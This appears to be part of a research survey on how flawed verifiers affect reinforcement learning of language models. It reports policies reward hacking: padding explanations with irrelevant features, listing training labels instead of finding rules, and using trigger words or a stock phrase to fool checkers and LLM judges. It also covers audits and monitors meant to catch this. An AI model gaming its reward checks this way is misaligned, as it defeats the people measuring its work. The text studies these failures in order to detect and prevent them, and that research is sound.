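Unlike ranking search systems, training changes the model that the verifier scores. Agreement with a fixed set of labels shows only how well a verifier judges existing outputs. Once its verdicts become rewards, the policy produces more of whatever the verifier accepts, so a mistake that affects one output in a hundred at the start may affect most of them by the end. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which the reward was based on whether an answer matched the policy's own majority answer. The reward's accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. In another case they cite, an answer checker was far more accurate than a rule-based one on fixed outputs, but the policy trained with it was only 0.8 points better.

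Few training experiments have used verifiers that a model wrote. He and colleagues trained with model-written contest tests, and Chen and colleagues trained with model-written answer keys for synonym and number tasks. These experiments show directly how generated verifiers affect a policy, but the effects can be too small to interpret. In He and colleagues' experiment, for example, the drop after training with TACO's tests amounts to one or two of the 105 test problems.

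Most of the evidence comes from verifiers that people wrote or deliberately damaged. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, degraded an exact checker in seven ways, and Egashira and colleagues added errors to an arithmetic checker. Such experiments show how a particular kind of error affects a policy, but not how often generated verifiers contain it. Two other studies used hand-written verifiers with unintentional flaws. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, used unit tests, and Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, used a logic checker. A language model could easily write verifiers with the same flaws. But both flaws make the verifier too lenient, so these studies give little evidence about wrong rejections, which are the more common problem on VerifierBench.

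### An exact checker and seven flawed versions

Arunkumar and colleagues' task is to explain a decision by an access gate, a list of rules that allows or blocks an agent's request to use a tool. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, the destination and whether the message contains personal data. Because only 124,416 requests are possible, a program can try them all and find every minimal sufficient reason for a decision. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values settle the decision regardless of the other features, and it is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient.

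The policy, Qwen3-4B, reads the request, the rules and the decision, then writes a short explanation. A program lists the features $E$ that the explanation cites. If $R$ contains every feature that belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, the exact checker calculates

$$P = \frac{|E \cap R|}{|E|}, \qquad Q = \max_{m} \frac{|E \cap m|}{|m|}$$

where $m$ ranges over the minimal sufficient reasons. $P$ is low if the explanation cites irrelevant features, and $Q$ is low if it leaves out much of every reason. The true reward is the harmonic mean of the two, minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision.

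The researchers trained the policy for 150 steps with each flawed version as the reward, and also scored every output with the exact checker. They measured each version's selection error, which is the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half. The last column of the table gives the true reward on 96 explanations for gates not used in training, with two values where there were two runs. The policy's true reward was 0.731 before training.

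| Verifier | What it gets wrong | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact checker | Nothing | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Checks only whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Uses $Q$ and ignores $P$ | 0.193 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks only the stated decision | 0.453 | 0.714 |
| Light noise | Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.080 | 0.821 |
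| Medium noise | Misreads 15% | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Heavy noise | Misreads 30% | 0.351 | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | Treats related features as the same | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the gate's rules | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| LLM judge | Claude Haiku picks out the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The sufficiency version scores padded explanations too highly. A sufficient set of features stays sufficient when more are added, so an explanation that cites nearly every feature gets full marks. One explanation from late in training cited eight features, five of them irrelevant, and scored 1.00 with the flawed version and 0.55 with the exact checker. In the two runs, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6. The explanations became shorter at the same time, so monitoring their length would not have revealed the padding. The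 recall-only version has the same flaw and produced the same behaviour.

The version with outdated rules was also inaccurate, ending 0.31 and 0.38 below the true reward in its two runs, but it did no clear harm because GRPO compares outputs within a group. Suppose three explanations have true scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. If a verifier scores them 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, every score is wrong, but the distances from the group average are still +0.2, 0 and −0.2, so training pushes the policy in the right direction. If a verifier instead rewards the third explanation for padding and scores them 0.9, 0.7 and 1.0, two of the scores are correct, but training reinforces the padded explanation most.

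With the outcome-only version, almost every explanation stated the right decision and earned the same reward, so 137 of the 150 training steps did not change the policy. It learned almost nothing about giving reasons.

Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that verifiers that score too high do more damage than those that score too low. Their data support this only when selection error is multiplied by the share of steps that changed the policy. Verifiers that score too high then do 2.3 times as much damage for a given error. Without this adjustment, sufficiency and medium noise have similar selection errors and do similar damage. The two sufficiency runs ended 0.20 and 0.23 below the average for the exact checker, compared with 0.19 and 0.22 for medium noise. The clearer difference is that a developer would more easily notice a problem with medium noise, where the training reward ended at 0.52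 and 0.35, than with sufficiency, where it ended at 1.00 and 0.99.

The selection errors in the table are also not true predictions, because the researchers calculated them after the runs. Sufficiency again did worse than the exact checker in all ten further runs, which used different software and the models Qwen3-4B and Phi-3.5-mini. But the gap was only 0.02 to 0.10, and the researchers could not explain why it was smaller than before. Giving Phi a better starting point widened its gap from 0.02 to 0.09, which suggests that a policy needs some competence before it can exploit the flaw.

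The policy also padded its output on public access rules it had never seen. It cited nearly every relevant feature but also many irrelevant ones. Its average score was still the highest of the six models compared, though not significantly. Even the measure used as ground truth in this experiment could therefore fail to reveal the padding. Generated scoring programs can have a similar flaw. For example, the argument-quality function in the previous section adds points for keywords but subtracts none for padding.

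### Leaky unit tests

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP exercises for 400 steps, with five runs for each of two rewards. One reward used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about 105 automatically generated tests per task from MBPP+. Zhang preregistered the main hypothesis and scored all the trained models on 292 other tasks with the larger test suites.

The policies trained with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training, but their pass rate on the other tasks was only 0.20 points lower (90% confidence interval: 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower). The extra reward therefore mostly shows that the original tests are easier to pass.

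The larger suites aren't perfect either. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them and found that about 48% were actually wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faulty tests, inputs that the task rules out, or time limits.

The many wrong acceptances did little harm, partly because the wrong programs were mostly mistakes that the model already made. Samples from the untrained model contained the same characteristic wrong outputs, and false positives remained at about 15% of rewarded programs throughout training. The policy could also learn little from the wrong programs, because all 55 in the largest single source of false positives were different, and a wrong solution to one exercise rarely helps with another. When right and wrong programs both passed, they earned the same reward, so GRPO did not favour the wrong ones. In about 12% of the groups with any accepted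 program, every accepted program was a false positive, so GRPO did favour wrong code.

The result covers small models and short tasks. Each reward improved the model by less than three points, so there was little improvement for the leaky tests to reduce. A loss of 0.74 points, the upper end of the interval, would be about a third of the average gain. False positives did not become more common in 800-step runs with two other small models, although the test on one of these models could have missed a moderate rise.

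### Listing labels instead of finding the rule

In Helff and colleagues' tasks, a model reads descriptions of several trains, labeled by whether they go east, and must write a logical rule that explains the labels, for example that a train goes east if it has a red car. The verifier runs the answer and checks whether it labels the given trains correctly. A list of the eastbound trains also passes, although it contains no rule and could not classify a new train.

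To detect such answers, the researchers rename every train and car but leave colours and other attributes unchanged. The renamed task is logically equivalent to the original, so a real rule still gives the right labels, but a list of the old names fails. The test needs only the model's answer, so it also works on models whose weights and reasoning are secret.

On 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 nano gave 368 answers that passed the original check but failed the renamed one. GPT-5 gave four. GPT-5 mini gave none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high, mostly on the hardest tasks. Helff and colleagues believe eight of the models had no RLVR training, and those eight gave no such answers. The comparison is only suggestive, because OpenAI does not publish its training methods and two Olmo models with RLVR training also gave none.

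Helff and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of a 7B Olmo model with identical settings, one rewarded by the original check and the other by the renamed one. With the original check, the training reward and the score on renamed tasks rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept rising while the score on renamed tasks levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renamed check, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment had only one run of each kind, but the difference is large.

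This flaw matters for generated verifiers because running an answer on the supplied examples is the obvious check for a model to write. Listing the labels works on every logic task, whereas the leaky unit tests in MBPP let through different wrong programs for each exercise.

### Why some errors are mild and others severe

Gupta and Joshi's survey explains much of the disagreement about flawed rewards by separating errors into three groups. In line with the theory, random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the policy can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse. The third group is systematic errors that the policy cannot exploit, which reduce accuracy gradually or do limited harm. The survey puts the leaky unit tests in this group.

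In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and randomly reversed all the test results for some groups of attempts. Training with clean rewards raised the score from 0.487 to 0.890. With 20% of groups reversed, the final score was within one percentage point of the clean result, though the 95% interval allows a loss of up to 2.9 points. Reversing a group changes the sign of every advantage in it, so on average 0.8 − 0.2, or 60%, of the learning signal remains. Reversing the results of individual attempts did more harm, even at a rate of 10%.

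Egashira and colleagues made an arithmetic checker accept every answer that contained a certain word, whereas Plesner and colleagues' errors were random. With a word associated with program code, the policy's success rate ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the clean checker. The policy had learned to write code and make up its output. With a polite opening word, the rate ended at 64.3%, because the policy could add the word and still do the arithmetic.

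Real verifiers can fail in the same way. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a stock opening phrase could sway an LLM judge. After training against that judge, the policy produced only that phrase in 94% of its outputs. But not every model-based verifier fails. When Plesner and colleagues had language models predict the test results, the best score was 0.871 with a 30B model and 0.704 with a 4B model, compared with 0.900 for the real tests. Each figure for a model-based verifier comes from a single run.

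Whether a policy learns a systematic error may depend on how many tasks share it. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested this with a tiny transformer and 64 multiplication problems. Their verifier always accepted one wrong answer per problem, which kept its leniency constant, but they varied how many problems had the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. After training, 2.5% were wrong when each problem had a different wrong answer, compared with 16% when all the problems shared one. Accuracy was 97% in the first case and 84% in the second.

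This happens because the problems share one set of parameters. When the verifier rejects an answer on one problem, training makes that answer less likely on the others too, and when the verifier accepts it, training makes it more likely. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts on only one problem therefore becomes less likely overall. The effect disappeared when each problem had its own parameters. The 16% figure is uncertain, because one run reached 56% and the median was 11%. But when Li and colleagues tripled the learning rate, the share of wrong answers rose in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average.

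Li and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about why earlier studies disagree, and it fits the contrast between the unit tests and the logic tasks. It also suggests a difference between two kinds of generated verifier, though no experiment has compared them. AutoPyVerifier writes one program for a whole benchmark, so every task is checked with the same gaps. When a model writes a separate program for each task, the gaps will vary more, unless the model keeps making the same omission.

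The evidence for the broader pattern is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and Gupta and Joshi found no training study of flawed verifiers for agent tasks.

### Audits before and during training

Some flaws can be detected before training starts. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. This count predicted where false positives would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the tasks it flagged, 46% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2% on the others. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would have removed about half of all false positives. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends a more active search, using a program to generate many outputs and find ones that the verifier wrongly accepts. But sampling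 from an untrained model can't detect behaviour that only appears later, as in the logic experiment.

Checking the policy on new tasks is not enough if the same flawed verifier scores it, because a policy that lists labels will list them on new tasks too. Zhang's held-out result was informative because it used a different set of tests for scoring. The renaming test is useful for the same reason, and it takes almost no extra work because it needs no new labels.

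Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that some independent information is necessary to detect wrongly accepted outputs. They consider a verifier with no false negatives and a monitor with access to the entire training record, including every output, verdict and update. The monitor cannot tell whether the accepted outputs were all valid or some were wrong, because the record would look the same either way. The proof assumes that the monitor has no other information about the task. A person who reads the padded explanations does have other information, and may well notice that they cite irrelevant features.

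Independent labels for a sample of accepted outputs can supply the missing information. Moya and colleagues also use these labels to correct the training updates, so that the model becomes less likely to produce errors the verifier accepts and more likely to produce valid outputs. In their language-model experiment, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell, and the correction reversed this trend. The outputs that a generated verifier rejects also need to be audited, since many of them may be valid.

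These audits have to be repeated because problems appear at different times. When Egashira and colleagues' checker accepted answers that were roughly right, its false positive rate approached 100% by about step 50. In the logic experiment, an audit at step 200 would have found almost nothing. Sample size also matters, because even if 60 accepted outputs all turn out to be valid, the true share of wrong ones could still be about 5%.

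Using a trusted verifier for some training steps helps, but it may be needed often. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using the correct verifier once every ten steps overcame most plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it every other step. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.

Another option is to update the verifier. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) reports that a frozen verifier made more errors as the policy improved, while training the two together reduced those errors and gave better results on all five benchmarks. That verifier was a neural network, so the result may not apply to verifier programs. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar study in which researchers retrained LLM judges on phrases that had fooled them. This prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives, but a new search found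 phrases that still fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

For generated programs, the evidence comes mainly from studies that repair the programs before training. *EvolveCoder* (2026) has a model add tests in several rounds, aimed at weaknesses that a pool of candidate solutions exposes. It then deletes tests that fewer than 10% of the candidates pass because they are probably unreliable. This could also remove good tests of very hard cases. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) repairs model-written web environments, where an agent may fail because the task is impossible. Three rounds of repair raised the share of feasible tasks from 48.6% to 90.7%, and policies learned better in the repaired environments.

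The number of errors a repair removes is a poor predictor of its value. In Li and colleagues' multiplication experiments, two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to final accuracies up to 38 points apart. The better repairs targeted wrong answers that the model tended to give on many problems. An audit of the model's current outputs can identify such answers, but none of these studies used an audit to repair a model-written verifier program during training.
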